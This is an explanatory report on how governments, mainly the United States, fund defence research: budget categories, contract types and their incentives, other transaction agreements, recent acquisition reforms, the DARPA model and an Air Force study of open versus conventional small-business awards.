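# Defence funding of new military technology as a source of state power, and what it means for AI

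## What defence research funding is and what states want from it

Defence research funding is the money governments spend on developing new weapons and military equipment. It pays companies, universities and government laboratories to investigate an idea, build a first working example and test it. Defence R&D (research and development) covers work that a defence ministry pays for or that has a military use, up to the tested prototype. Buying the finished weapon in quantity is procurement, which has a separate budget. The atomic bomb, stealth aircraft and satellite navigation all came out of this spending, as did many devices that never worked or that no army wanted.

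The United States spends far more on defence research than any of its allies. Its Defense Department, which the current administration calls the Department of War, had $143.3 billion for research, development, test and evaluation in the fiscal year that ended in September 2025, according to the department's *RDT&E Programs (R-1)* (2026). Governments justify this spending by the power they expect to gain from it. Whether they gain that power is an old question, and artificial intelligence has made it pressing, because private investors funded most of the technology and defence ministries are now trying to buy, steer or control it.

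Governments sponsored new weapons long before 1940, but mostly in bursts. A navy would pay for a gun or an engine, and the money stopped when the work was done or the war was over. That pattern ended with the Second World War. In 1941 President Roosevelt set up the Office of Scientific Research and Development under the engineer Vannevar Bush, who placed contracts with universities and companies instead of drafting their scientists into military laboratories. Those contracts produced radar sets and the proximity fuse, which explodes a shell near its target, while the Army ran the Manhattan Project to build the atomic bomb. Bush's office closed after the war, but the spending continued. Congress created the Office of Naval Research in 1946, which kept university scientists on military money, and rivalry with the Soviet Union made the arrangement permanent. By 1955 defence took 85% of all federal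 R&D money, according to *Federal R&D Funding, by Budget Function* (National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics, 2026). The share fell to about half by 1965 as civilian research grew, climbed to 69% in 1986 and stood at 53% in 2024, never dropping below 45% in those seventy years.

### From appropriation to purchase

To illustrate how the US funds defence research, suppose an Army office wants a truck-mounted device that disables small drones with a pulse of microwaves. Army officials include the project in the President's annual budget request as part of a program element, the line item that funds a particular research activity. By law, the President must submit the request to Congress by the first Monday in February, for the fiscal year that starts on 1 October. House and Senate committees revise the amounts, both chambers pass the same bill, and the President signs it. The signed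 bill provides an appropriation, which is legal permission to commit a certain sum to a certain purpose.

The US defence budget often runs late. *FY2026 Department of Defense Appropriations* (2026), by the Congressional Research Service, Congress's nonpartisan research staff, traces the delays to the 2026 budget. The Pentagon published its request in pieces between May and June 2025. Congress missed the October deadline, and a 42-day shutdown followed. A stopgap law then kept funding near the old level until 30 January, but barred the Pentagon from using that year's funds to start any new research programme. Full-year funding arrived on 3 February 2026, after the House passed it by 217 votes to 214. An Army office with a new microwave project would have lost the first four months of the financial year.

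Once the money is available, it goes to an agency such as one of the Army's own research organisations or the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds riskier projects and had about $4.1 billion in 2025. The agency signs a research contract, in which the state pays an outside firm or university to investigate or build something whose success is uncertain. The contract's terms determine who pays if the work costs more than planned.

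The Pentagon sorts the work into numbered categories, listed in the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024). Under basic research (6.1), university physicists might study how short microwave pulses upset electronic circuits, without a particular device in mind. Universities get nearly half of the Pentagon's basic research money. Applied research (6.2) has a practical aim, such as a pulse generator small enough for a truck. In advanced technology development (6.3), a company builds a rough prototype and tries it on a test range. The Army's 2026 budget has $12.6 million for applied research on countering small drones and $7.8 million for advanced technology development in the same field, so a project like this is still cheap at these stages.

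Costs rise as a technology gets closer to use. Category 6.4 pays for components and prototypes that engineers can test in conditions close to those in the field, and 6.5 pays for the full engineering of a version that soldiers could use and a factory could make. The Department of War's 2025 figures below show the scale of each category.

| Budget category | What the money buys | 2025, $ billion |
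|---|---|---|
| 6.1 Basic research | Knowledge, with no particular product in view | 2.7 |
| 6.2 Applied research | Investigation towards a practical aim | 6.2 |
| 6.3 Advanced technology development | Early working versions and trials | 9.8 |
| 6.4 Advanced component development and prototypes | Prototypes and their tests | 35.7 |
| 6.5 System development and demonstration | Engineering of the version meant for service | 23.9 |
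| 6.6 Management support | Running and supporting the other work | 12.7 |
| 6.7 Operational system development | Upgrades to weapons in service or cleared for full production | 51.4 |
| 6.8 Software and digital technology pilots | Trials of new ways to buy and build software | 0.9 |

The Pentagon calls the first three categories its science and technology budget, and analysts watch it closely because future weapons draw on the research it funds. In 2025 it made up 13% of the total. The largest category, by a wide margin, pays for improving existing weapons.

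Two numbers circulate for American defence research because the government has left budget categories 6.7 and 6.8 out of its R&D statistics since 2017. It does not count upgrading a weapon already in service as experimental work. The Pentagon's research accounts held $148.1 billion in 2024, of which $51.4 billion was in those two categories. The remaining $96.7 billion, plus nuclear weapons research at the Department of Energy and some smaller items, makes up the official defence R&D total of $105.7 billion. That total is a better guide than the $148.1 billion to spending on weapons that do not yet exist.

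If the microwave truck passes its tests, the Army still has to buy it. The money for that comes from a separate procurement title of the appropriations act ($167.5 billion in 2026, against $145.9 billion for research) and must be requested well in advance. Many prototypes never get from research to procurement, a gap known in the business as the valley of death. Those that do may return to the research budget for years afterwards for upgrades, under category 6.7.

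### Why the state has to pay

Part of the reason states fund defence research, rather than leaving arms manufacturers to pay for it, applies to research of any kind. In *Research and development*, the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, argues that private markets would often underfund high-risk and basic research, whose returns are uncertain and slow.

Weapons developers also face monopsony, a market with a single buyer. Unlike a phone maker, which can sell to consumers worldwide, a company that invents a microwave weapon can offer it to its own government, and to foreign governments only with that government's permission. A half-finished weapon is worth almost nothing to anyone except the company's own government.

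Suppose, for illustration, that the device costs $100 million to develop and has a one in four chance of working. To break even on average, the company needs $400 million of profit from sales if it succeeds. But by then it has already spent the $100 million, and the Army is the only customer. The Army can offer slightly more than the cost of manufacture, and the company is better off accepting than scrapping the design. A sensible company would foresee this and not start the project. When the state pays for development as it proceeds, it takes on most of the risk, and the company no longer depends on the Army offering a good price at the end.

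Some firms have developed weapons mainly with their own money and without a guaranteed buyer. In the 1980s Northrop spent more than a billion dollars, mostly its own, on the F-20 fighter, built three and sold none. Most firms have learned to avoid that risk.

The argument is weaker for dual-use technology, which has both civilian and military uses, because the state is only one of many customers. It need not pay for the invention, but it loses the control that a sole buyer has. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Pentagon relies increasingly on technology that private firms developed for commercial markets. The Pentagon also influences university research, supplying 46% of federal funding in computer and information sciences and 62% in aerospace engineering. Even the people who keep the accounts find it hard to separate civilian from military research. The European Defence Agency,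 in *Defence Data 2025-2026* (2026), describes governments reclassifying civilian research as military after the fact, and gives satellite navigation and AI as examples.

### How much states spend

Defence has been taking a growing share of public research funding in OECD countries. Total government R&D budgets fell by 4.1% in real terms in 2024, while defence R&D budgets rose by 1.2%, with much larger rises in the European Union (11.5%) and Japan (17.9%), according to the OECD (2026). Over the past decade, defence R&D budgets grew by 75%, nearly twice as fast as overall R&D spending (OECD, 2025).

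The table shows where individual countries stand. It uses OECD data, which the German research ministry BMFTR republishes in *Government expenditure on research and development in selected OECD countries*. Defence R&D is calculated as total public R&D minus civil R&D. Amounts are in dollars, adjusted for price differences between countries.

| Country | Year | Defence R&D, $ billion | Share of public R&D |
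|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 2024 | 106.7 | 52% |
| South Korea | 2023 | 6.0 | 16% |
| Germany | 2024 | 4.8 | 8% |
| United Kingdom | 2023 | 3.9 | 16% |
| Japan | 2024 | 2.8 | 3% |
| Sweden | 2024 | 0.2 | 4% |

France is missing from that data. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Government Expenditures on Defense Research and Development*, it spent $1.4 billion in 2017, a little less than Germany, and the United States accounted for 81% of the OECD total that year. Germany's spending has since roughly tripled.

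Defence's share of government R&D can rise while defence research shrinks. The White House's proposed budget for 2026 would have cut defence research by 3.4%, but it would have raised defence's share of federal R&D from 51% to 61% because it cut civilian research by a third. The Pentagon's broader research accounts are growing, though. Congress voted $144.9 billion for 2026, a separate 2025 law added $65.5 billion, and the Pentagon has asked for $343.7 billion for 2027.

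The European Defence Agency reports that the 27 EU members spent €17 billion on defence R&D in 2025 and expect to spend €20 billion in 2026. The 2025 figure was 4.0% of their defence spending, compared with 28% for buying equipment. The true R&D figure is probably somewhat higher, because some governments count the development of major weapons as part of the purchase. A few countries do most of the R&D.

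There is no reliable figure for China's spending on defence research. Beijing announced a defence budget of 1.91 trillion yuan ($277 billion) for 2026. When it publishes a breakdown, the usual headings are personnel, training and maintenance, and equipment, with no separate figure for research. *What Does China Really Spend on its Military?*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that the official budget also omits some military R&D. Outside estimates mostly cover total military spending. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, estimated $336 billion for 2025. The Pentagon put actual spending 32% to 63% above the official budget. *Estimating China's Defense Spending* (Fravel, Gilboy and Heginbotham, 2024) rejects claims of $700 billion as exaggerated and estimates $471 billion for 2024, after adjusting for lower Chinese prices.

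Research spending is among the weakest parts of these estimates. SIPRI starts from Beijing's own total and adds what it thinks is missing (Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, 2025), including extra military research. In an older commentary, SIPRI acknowledged that its allowance for this research was large enough to give China one of the world's highest ratios of research to procurement spending. It has since revised its method.

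Any single figure for China's military research spending depends on a guess about research's share of its military budget, but a crude range can be calculated. If the share were about 17%, as in the Pentagon's 2026 appropriation, SIPRI's total for Chinese military spending would imply some $58 billion a year for research. At the European share of 4%, it would imply $13 billion. Using Fravel and colleagues' larger total, the figures would be $82 billion and $19 billion. China may therefore spend less on military research than the European Union, or more than half as much as the United States.

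### What states want in return

State power is a state's ability to get its way. A government that funds weapons research may hope to gain power against rivals, in the economy and over its own population. These are separate measures of a project's success, because it can do well on one and badly on another.

Defence research can give a state a military advantage over its rivals. The natural measure of this advantage is the technological lead, the time between one state fielding a capability and a rival fielding its equal. If the microwave truck works and the adversary needs six years to match it, the Army has a six-year lead. But if the adversary learns to shield its drones by the following spring, the Army has gained very little, even if the engineering is good.

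Economic capacity is the wealth, skill and industry a state can draw on. Research can add to it through spillovers, which are benefits to people or firms other than those who paid for the work or did it. For example, a cheaper microwave amplifier might end up in phone masts. But defence research also takes engineers away from civilian work, since those who spend five years on the truck are not designing phone masts.

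Authority at home means the state's power over firms and people inside its borders. A ministry that provides most of a company's income can influence what it builds, whom it sells to and what it keeps secret. The state may also use the technology domestically, since a device that downs an enemy's drone will also down a smuggler's or a journalist's. Governments rarely give domestic authority as a reason for defence research, and no statistical office publishes a series on it, so the evidence is thinner than for the other two aims. The aims also conflict, because secrecy that protects a lead over rivals keeps civilian firms from using the result, and a ministry that puts too much pressure on its suppliers may lose the best of them to other customers.

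## How a research contract shares cost, risk and rights

A research contract has to settle who may use the results as well as who pays for overruns. American practice on both points goes back to 1940, when Roosevelt set up the committee that grew into Vannevar Bush's Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD). The committee began buying research from outsiders with almost no precedent to follow.

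### The wartime contract

OSRD spent $536 million through more than 2,500 contracts (Gross and Sampat, *Organizing Crisis Innovation*, 2020). Universities and other nonprofit institutions held over 800 of them, worth more than $330 million (National Academies, *Scientific Communication and National Security*, 1982). The rest went mostly to industrial firms.

The contractor promised to investigate a stated problem and report its findings by a certain date, but not to deliver a working device. Officials described the objective in general terms and left the method to the scientists. They wrote contracts for short periods, often six months, with an informal understanding that they would extend the contract if the work went well. Most contractors started work after receiving a letter of intent, weeks or months before the contract was signed.

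Under the rule of "no gain, no loss", the state repaid the cost of the work and added no profit. Wages and materials were easy to count, but a laboratory also shares buildings, heating and office staff with other projects. OSRD covered these overheads with a flat addition to labour costs, 50% for universities and 100% for firms. When its accountants reviewed the largest contractors after the war, they found that about half had received too much for overheads, a tenth had received too little, and the rest had broken even. A flat rate also gives a contractor a reason to spend more on wages. If a university's true overheads were 30% of wages, it gained 20 cents on every extra dollar of payroll. OSRD later moved universities to a sliding scale and repaid firms according to their own accounts.

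Patents caused more trouble, because the first contracts let the government alone decide whether to patent an invention and who could use it. Several firms refused to sign. They were lending their best engineers at cost, often in fields where they had already spent their own money, and the government could have licensed the results to their competitors but not to them. After long negotiations, the two sides agreed on what became known as the long-form clause, which gave the firm the first right to patent and the government a permanent, royalty-free licence for military purposes. OSRD had wanted the licence to cover every government use.

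A second version, the short form, gave the government presumptive ownership of inventions. OSRD used it where public money had built the laboratory, as with radar at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), and in medical research. Officials began atomic contracts on the long form and switched them to the short form once a bomb looked possible. So the state left commercial rights with firms whose help it needed quickly, and kept ownership where it had paid for the laboratory or the invention mattered most to its power. Some New Deal Democrats objected to firms owning what the public had paid for. Bush answered that firms would not take part otherwise, and that the government needed only a free licence to fight the war.

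### What each type of contract rewards

Scientists accepted "no gain, no loss" partly because their country was at war. In peacetime a firm wants a fee, and the size of the fee can depend on what the work costs. The common contract types are versions of one formula, in which T is the target cost, A is the actual cost, F is the target fee, and s is the firm's share of any difference between T and A.

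Fee = F − s × (A − T)

State pays = A + fee

Suppose the target cost is $100 million, the target fee is $8 million and the work ends up costing $120 million. Under a cost-plus-fixed-fee contract, the firm's share of the overrun, s, is zero, so it keeps its $8 million fee and the state pays $128 million. Under an incentive contract with an 80/20 split, the state bears 80% of the $20 million overrun and the firm bears 20%, or $4 million. The firm's fee falls to $4 million and the state pays $124 million. Under a fixed price of $108 million, s is one, so the state pays $108 million and the firm loses $12 million.

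The table also includes a case where the work costs only $90 million, and a contract type that US law forbids. Amounts are in millions of dollars.

| Contract | Firm's share (s) | Fee if cost is 90 | State pays | Fee if cost is 120 | State pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost plus fixed fee | 0 | 8 | 98 | 8 | 128 |
| Cost plus incentive fee, 80/20 | 0.2 | 10 | 100 | 4 | 124 |
| Fixed price of 108 | 1 | 18 | 108 | −12 | 108 |
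| Cost plus 8% of cost (illegal) | −0.08 | 7.2 | 97.2 | 9.6 | 129.6 |

The last row shows why fees set as a percentage of cost are banned, because the firm earns eight cents on every dollar it wastes. In 1956 the Comptroller General, who heads Congress's audit office, ruled that overhead rates fixed in advance violated the same ban. That ruling would have prohibited OSRD's early method.

A firm paid a fixed fee earns the same fee whether it wastes money or saves it, so it may keep idle engineers on the project, or charge the project for equipment that will be useful on the next job. It also has a reason to bid low, because the state repays whatever the work turns out to cost. A firm that expects the work to cost $100 million may beat an honest rival by offering to do it for $70 million. The low bid reduces the firm's fee, which officials usually set in proportion to the estimate, but only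 by a small amount.

With a fixed price, the firm keeps every dollar it saves, so it has good reason to be efficient but also to inflate its cost estimate. If the true expected cost is $100 million and the firm persuades officials that it is $110 million, it gains $10 million under a fixed price, $2 million under the 80/20 split and nothing under a fixed fee agreed beforehand. To counter this, Congress passed the Truth in Negotiations Act, which requires firms on larger contracts without competition to show officials their cost data.

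Fixed prices are hard to use for research because nobody knows in advance what it will cost. If a project is equally likely to cost $80 million or $160 million, a firm paid $120 million breaks even on average, but a small firm may not survive a $40 million loss. It will ask for much more or not bid. A firm already losing money may skimp on tests, and if no other firm can finish the weapon, the state may have to rescue it and bear the risk the contract was meant to transfer. Williamson (1967), in *The Economics of Defense Contracting*, doubted that either adjusting profit incentives or monitoring progress would fix defence contracting.

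### Production as the prize

These formulas cover only development, but most of the profit from a successful weapon comes later, when the state buys it in quantity. Rogerson (1989) argued in *Profit Regulation of Defense Contractors and Prizes for Innovation* that this profit works as a prize for research, and that a workable system of defence procurement must offer such a prize.

He argues that officials can pay for engineers' hours, but cannot write a contract for an idea that nobody has had yet, or check whether a firm put its best people on the problem. They can recognise a good design once it exists, so the state lets firms compete on designs and gives the winner the production work, which by then no other firm can easily do. If regulators held the production price down to cost, firms would gain nothing by winning and would have little reason to put money or talent into the competition.

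The profit comes from the way the state prices successive batches. According to the Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA, 2013), a research centre that works for the Pentagon, the firm agrees a fixed price for a batch, finds cheaper ways to build it and keeps the difference. Officials eventually discover the lower cost, but by then the firm has earned its profit.

Rogerson used share prices to estimate the prizes on twelve major aerospace projects and found that the prizes were large. The method works because share prices already reflect investors' guesses about each bidder's chances. If two firms are competing for a contract worth $200 million in profit, and investors give each an even chance, each firm's market value already includes $100 million for the contract. On the day of the decision, the winner's value rises by $100 million and the loser's falls by $100 million, and the two movements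 add up to the prize. The method measures what investors expected the firm to earn, which may differ from what it eventually earned.

The theory also explains why firms bid for development work at a loss. Suppose a firm expects to lose $12 million on development and to earn $60 million in production if the Army buys the weapon. With a one in two chance of purchase, its expected production earnings are $30 million, for a net gain of $18 million. With a one in ten chance, they are $6 million, for a net loss of $6 million, and a sensible firm declines. If the state often funds prototypes and then buys none of them, firms come to expect less from production. They then want full payment for research in advance, or they move their engineers to other work. A firm that has accepted a loss on development in the hope of production also has a strong reason to lobby for the purchase, whether or not the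 weapon is good.

Two things weaken the link between prize and effort. The Pentagon lets contractors include some of the research they choose for themselves in the overheads it pays, so part of the "company money" at stake is public. The profit on a production contract also pays for more than invention. Rogerson's *An Economic Framework for Analyzing DoD Profit Policy* (1992) describes the profit that officials calculate for a sole supplier as several payments with different economic functions, so a high margin is not by itself evidence of a large reward for research.

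### An other transaction agreement, step by step

The Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the rulebook for US government purchasing, fixes many of the terms of an ordinary contract. Other transaction agreements fall outside it, and the two sides can negotiate almost every term. Agencies use them mainly for prototypes. Congress gave DARPA the power to make these agreements in 1989 and later extended it to the whole Defense Department, according to *Other Transaction Agreements* (2025), a study by GAO, Congress's audit office. The Pentagon's 2025 agreements with leading AI companies were of this type.

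If the Army wants a start-up to build its drone-killing microwave truck, someone with the authority to sign must approve the project. *Authority of the Department of Defense to carry out certain prototype projects*, a section of the U.S. Code, gives that authority to the directors of DARPA and the Defense Innovation Unit (an office that buys commercial technology), the secretaries of the Army, Navy and Air Force, and anyone else the Secretary of Defense designates. In practice, specially trained agreements officers negotiate the terms.

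The project must then meet one of four conditions:

- a nontraditional contractor or a nonprofit research institution takes part
- every significant participant is a small business or a nontraditional contractor
- the firm and the state share the cost
- a senior official approves an exception

A nontraditional contractor is a firm that has gone at least a year without working on a Pentagon contract subject to the full cost accounting standards, the rules for how contractors assign their costs. The start-up qualifies easily, but so does Microsoft. A clause in the defence policy act for 2026 may let firms with billions of dollars in Pentagon contracts keep the status as long as their research and bidding costs stay below $1.1 million, according to *How Billion-Dollar Companies May Benefit From One Defense Bill Provision* (2026).

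Next, the Army invites proposals, either directly or through a consortium, a standing group of firms and universities whose manager charges a fee to pass on requests and payments. About half the money for prototype agreements goes through consortia. In one Space Force project, officials replaced the usual formal procedure with oral presentations and cut two to three months from a selection they had expected to take five.

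The two sides then negotiate from what GAO calls a "blank sheet of paper". The hardest part is often data rights, which determine who may use the unpublished drawings and source code that a patent licence does not cover. Standard defence contracts have long tied these rights to who paid. If the state funded everything, it could use the data freely, and if the firm did, the state's rights were narrow. Government purpose rights fell between the two and let the state give the data to another firm for government work but not for commercial sale. If the Army signs away too much, only the start-up can repair the trucks or build more of them, and it can charge more as a result. But if the Army demands too much, the start-up may walk away, as OSRD's contractors did.

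Audits are negotiable too. The Army may accept the start-up's ordinary commercial accounts instead of requiring a special accounting system, which leaves it knowing less about what the work costs. It can also tie payment to milestones, for example $3 million when the generator reaches a certain power and $5 million when the truck brings down a drone at one kilometre. The firm then bears more of the technical risk than under a cost-plus contract, but it can lose no more than one stage's work before either side reconsiders. Some of these agreements also let the firm leave without the government's consent, whereas under a standard contract only the government may end the work at will.

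If the prototype succeeds and the original award was competitive, the Army can buy trucks from the same firm without a new competition, through either another such agreement or a standard contract. Above $100 million, a senior official must approve in writing. In Rogerson's terms, this makes the prize more certain, because no rival can take the production work from the firm that did the research. It also leaves the Army without a competing offer to show what a fair price would be.

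The right to buy a technology does not guarantee that the purchase will succeed. The Army gave Microsoft a ten-year production agreement worth up to $21.9 billion for augmented-reality headsets, found faults in the hardware and software, and scaled the programme down. It had committed about $1.4 billion by April 2025.

### How much money moves this way, and at what price

Pentagon spending through other transaction agreements grew from $1.8 billion in 2016 to more than $18 billion in 2024. GovSpend's *Other Transactions*, a market analysis of federal procurement data, reports $17.9 billion for 2025 and $8.9 billion for part of 2026. The 2025 figure equals about an eighth of the Pentagon's research budget, although some of the money buys finished products.

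Critics say the agreements hide costs and help firms that never needed help. Stockton, in the news outlet More Perfect Union (2026), quotes researchers at two Washington think tanks who expect less scrutiny and higher prices. She also quotes Lockheed Martin's chief executive telling investors that the shift away from cost-based negotiation was a "golden opportunity". Lockheed, Northrop Grumman and L3Harris, all long-established prime contractors, were among the ten largest recipients in 2025. Competition is also declining more widely. Across all types of contract, 7,294 companies that won at least 90% of their money from the Army, Navy or Air Force without competing received $97 billion in 2025, up 57% in a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Thousands of Pentagon Vendors Operate Mostly Without Competition* (2026).

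Supporters answer that the agreements are fast and bring in firms that would otherwise avoid the Pentagon. The Army signed three for an air defence vehicle in 2018 and 2019 and had the first vehicles in service in 2021. Space officials told GAO that terms close to commercial practice had attracted satellite makers who would not otherwise have worked with them. Newer firms are among the large recipients. Anduril, a start-up founded in 2017, received $375 million in 2025, compared with Lockheed's $399 million.

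The Pentagon's records are too incomplete to settle the argument over other transaction agreements. Some 94% of the money from 2021 to 2024 went to agreements with significant nontraditional participation, but the department does not know how much of that $59 billion reached the nontraditional firms themselves, or how many prototypes led to production under standard contracts. On pricing, its own officials' choices support the critics. Of 18 weapon projects GAO reviewed that had used the agreements for prototypes, ten had moved or planned to move to standard contracts before production. Officials said those contracts gave them a better view of costs. One who had signed a production agreement thought the government would have struck a better deal under the ordinary rules. The case for other transactions is therefore stronger for prototypes, where speed matters and the sums are smaller, than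 for mass production.

### The rules after the 2025 and 2026 reforms

The Trump administration has pushed for both flexible agreements and fixed prices. In March 2025 the Defense Secretary made other transactions the default for software, and in April the President ordered a general preference for them in defence purchasing. Congress passed the defence policy act for 2026 in December. According to Nextgov's *NDAA* (2026), the act lets a firm that wins an open call for commercial products receive a production deal without further competition, and raises the contract values at which firms must follow the cost accounting standards and certify their cost data. The act went less far than the bills that fed into it. In an interview with Federal News Network, *The 2026 NDAA reshaped acquisition. Here's a peek at 2027 reforms* (2026), the acquisition specialist Stephanie Barna suggested that this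 was because the Pentagon had already made many of the changes through its own policies.

On 30 April 2026 the President made fixed-price contracts the default across the government. Under the FAR Council's *Agency Implementation of Executive Order 14402* (2026), the head of the Defense Department, or a senior political appointee, must approve a written justification for any other type of contract worth $100 million or more. Research and development contracts are exempt, and so is pre-production development of major weapons. Officials can therefore still use cost-plus contracts for the work this report is mainly about. They must still record why they chose cost-plus, and should not keep using it once they know enough to set a price.

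The two reforms work poorly together in production. A good fixed price depends on a good estimate, and the 2026 act requires fewer firms to show how they reached theirs. The Project on Government Oversight, or POGO (2026), a watchdog group, has asked Congress to strengthen the Truth in Negotiations Act instead.

Much of the new rulebook is still provisional. Since March 2026, the Pentagon has used a rewritten chapter on contract types under a temporary departure from the old regulation. The law firm Pillsbury's *Revolutionary FAR Overhaul* (2026) reports that regulators began proposing permanent replacements on 23 June, with changes to twenty parts of the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR). The White House Office of Management and Budget's announcement (2026) describes these proposals as the first of three releases.

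Data rights may also change. The House and Senate versions of the defence policy bill for 2027 would both make government purpose rights the default, though the Senate version defines them more narrowly (Field, 2026, *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA*). That would bring defence contracts closer to OSRD's long-form terms, under which the firm kept the commercial market and the state could use the invention for its own purposes. The House passed its version in July by 216 votes to 212. In mid-November, after Republicans lost both chambers in the midterm elections, Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) still listed the bill as unfinished business for the outgoing Congress.

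## How funders choose what gets invented

Somebody has to choose which invention to fund before a contract can settle who pays for it and who may use it. Suppose small drones keep destroying the Army's trucks. Officials can specify the product they want, such as a microwave generator of a certain power, and ask firms to build it. They can instead give an expert a budget to back several rival approaches and drop the ones that fail. Or they can ask firms what they have that might help, and might hear from a company that makes netting for fish farms.

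The best way to choose what to fund depends on who has the relevant knowledge. Officials know what soldiers need, but they can only specify a device that somebody has already thought of. Firms know their own technology but may not know that an army could use it. An expert can connect the need to the technology, but may spend public money on a pet idea. Most American weapons money follows written requirements, and DARPA is the best-known exception.

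### The DARPA model

The Eisenhower administration set up DARPA, at first called ARPA, in February 1958, four months after the Soviet Union launched the first satellite. DARPA has no laboratories. It employs about a hundred programme managers, mostly scientists and engineers from universities, firms and the armed services, who usually stay three to five years. To start a programme, a manager has to persuade the director. Since the 1970s, managers have had to answer a list of plain questions that George Heilmeier drew up when he was director. These include what the manager is trying to do, how people do it today, who will care if it works, what it will cost and how to check progress midway.

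If the director agrees, the manager publishes a call that sets a target and leaves the method open, then funds several teams that take different approaches. Each contract has milestones. When a team misses one, the manager can stop its funding and give more to a team that is doing better. Towards the end, the manager looks for a military service willing to take over the result.

Being able to cancel projects early can save money. Suppose ten approaches each have a one in ten chance of working, and each costs $12 million to complete. Funding all ten costs $120 million and gives a 65% chance that at least one succeeds. If the first $2 million of each project pays for a trial that typically rules out eight of the ten, and never rejects a good one, the manager spends $20 million on trials and $20 million on finishing the other two, for the same chance of success. The saving shrinks if the trial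 is less accurate, or if managers are afraid to cancel projects that have supporters in Congress.

*DARPA's Role in Machine Learning* (Alspector and Dietterich, 2020) describes a speech recognition programme that began in 1971 and worked this way. The target was a system that could, within five years, follow connected speech from many speakers with fewer than 10% errors in meaning, using 1,000 words and a restricted grammar. One team at Carnegie Mellon University built Hearsay, which combined the guesses of several specialised modules. Another built Dragon on a hidden Markov model, a statistical model that infers the most likely sequence of words from the sounds. In 1976 Harpy, a Carnegie Mellon system that borrowed from both, met the target. DARPA still declined to fund a follow-on, because a system tied to so narrow a grammar was of little use. A team can meet its milestone without producing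 anything useful if the manager chose the wrong milestone.

Discretion also lets a manager fund work that goes against prevailing opinion. In the same article, Daphne Koller recalls that when she was a young professor at Stanford, the DARPA manager Dave Gunning funded her work on probability in a programme where nearly everyone else used formal logic. A review panel of logicians might well have turned her down. Her methods handled uncertain data better, and Gunning and others at DARPA wrote them into the call for the next programme.

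### When the model suits a problem

Azoulay, Fuchs, Goldstein and Kearney, in *Funding Breakthrough Research* (2019), define the ARPA model by its administrative flexibility and its programme directors' authority to design programmes, pick projects and manage them actively. They argue that it suits research with a practical mission on technologies near the bottom of their S-curve, in fields where ideas do not easily reach the people who could use them.

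The first condition, a mission, helps the manager decide which projects to cancel. Research into how turbulence works, with no use in view, does not meet it. The second condition concerns the S-curve, the usual shape of a technology's progress, which is slow at first, then steep, then flat. Early on, a few million dollars may show whether rapid progress is possible. Near the end, firms are already improving the product and a public manager has little to add, so a project to cut a jet engine's fuel consumption by 1% does not meet this condition. The last condition concerns the manager's work as a broker, which is wasted where researchers, manufacturers and users already talk to each other.

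Some agencies modelled on DARPA took its name but did not get its freedom. Congress gave the new Department of Homeland Security its own version in 2002, but the department's leaders kept control of the money and spent much of it on the short-term needs of their existing agencies. The energy version, ARPA-E, did let its directors overrule reviewers' scores. But the Energy Department does not buy batteries or power stations in bulk, so a successful project has to find private investors, whereas a DARPA project can hope for a military buyer. The White House science adviser Eric Lander proposed a health version in 2021 that copied DARPA's limited terms and its freedom to stop funding at a moment's notice, according to The Cancer Letter's *ARPA-H would launch 1,000 drugs, Eric Lander promises NIH advisors*. Medicine has a mission, but its eventual buyers are hospitals and insurers.

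The case for DARPA rests mostly on histories like Alspector and Dietterich's, which was written for a magazine feature on the agency's impact. People remember the internet and stealth aircraft better than the failures. A statistical test would need a group of projects that narrowly missed funding for reasons unrelated to their merit, but DARPA's managers choose projects freely, which doesn't create such a group.

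### Open and conventional competitions in the Air Force

A US Air Force reform did create such a group for the method of inviting any useful idea. Under the Small Business Innovation Research (SBIR) programme, federal agencies with large research budgets must reserve for small firms part of the money they spend on outside research. A Phase 1 award pays for a feasibility study, and a larger Phase 2 award pays for a prototype. After that, the firm needs a contract from some other budget.

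Until 2018 the Air Force told applicants what to work on. One topic asked for a cheap and durable replacement for the silver paint on advanced aircraft. In May 2018 it began running an Open topic alongside these Conventional ones, in which a firm could propose anything the Air Force might need. *Opening up Military Innovation* (Howell, Rathje and colleagues, 2024; final version in the *Journal of Political Economy*, 2025) compared the two.

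In both kinds of competition, three officials separately scored each proposal on its technology, its team and its commercial prospects. Within a topic, the highest scorers won until the money ran out. If there was money for ten awards, the tenth firm won and the eleventh got nothing, although their scores might have been almost the same. The method, called regression discontinuity, treats firms just above and just below such a cutoff as if chance had decided between them, and compares what happened to them afterwards. In simplified form, the economists estimated

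Outcome = b × Won + c × (Won × Open) + rank, score and topic effects

where b is the effect of winning a Conventional award and b + c is the effect of winning an Open one. Firms far from the cutoff counted for less. The economists found no bunching of firms just above the line, which would have suggested that evaluators were nudging favourites over it, and firms on either side looked alike before the award.

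The main sample is 2,283 firms that applied between 2017 and 2019 and had never won an SBIR award. Of these, 1,227 applied to 328 Conventional topics and 1,056 to six Open ones. The economists followed the firms until January 2023. The table gives effects in percentage points, and its averages cover winners and losers in both programmes.

| What the firm did after the award decision | Average | Effect of a Conventional win | Effect of an Open win |
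|---|---|---|---|
| Won a Pentagon contract outside SBIR, above $50,000 | 16.6% | −8.6 | +11.4 |
| Raised venture capital | 9.2% | −0.6 | +11.8 |
| Obtained a patent | 11.2% | −8.7 | +8.9 |
| Obtained a patent of above-median originality | 3.6% | −1.4 | +7.0 |
| Won at least two more SBIR awards | 3.1% | +9.3 | −0.7 |

An Open award was worth about $50,000 for three months of work, against $150,000 for nine months in the Conventional programme, but it helped the firm far more. The article's text puts the venture capital effect at 178% of the average, but its table implies about 128%. The likely reason is the prospect of larger contracts later. A start-up could use the award to find a customer in the Air Force and then show investors that a very large buyer was interested. This fits Rogerson's theory that the profit on production is the real reward for defence research.

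The direction of this result is more certain than its size. The gap between the two programmes in later Pentagon contracts is 20 points, but the 95% range runs from about 1 point to 39. In the larger set of 21,365 proposals going back to 2003, the gap is 9.4 points and the estimate is much more precise.

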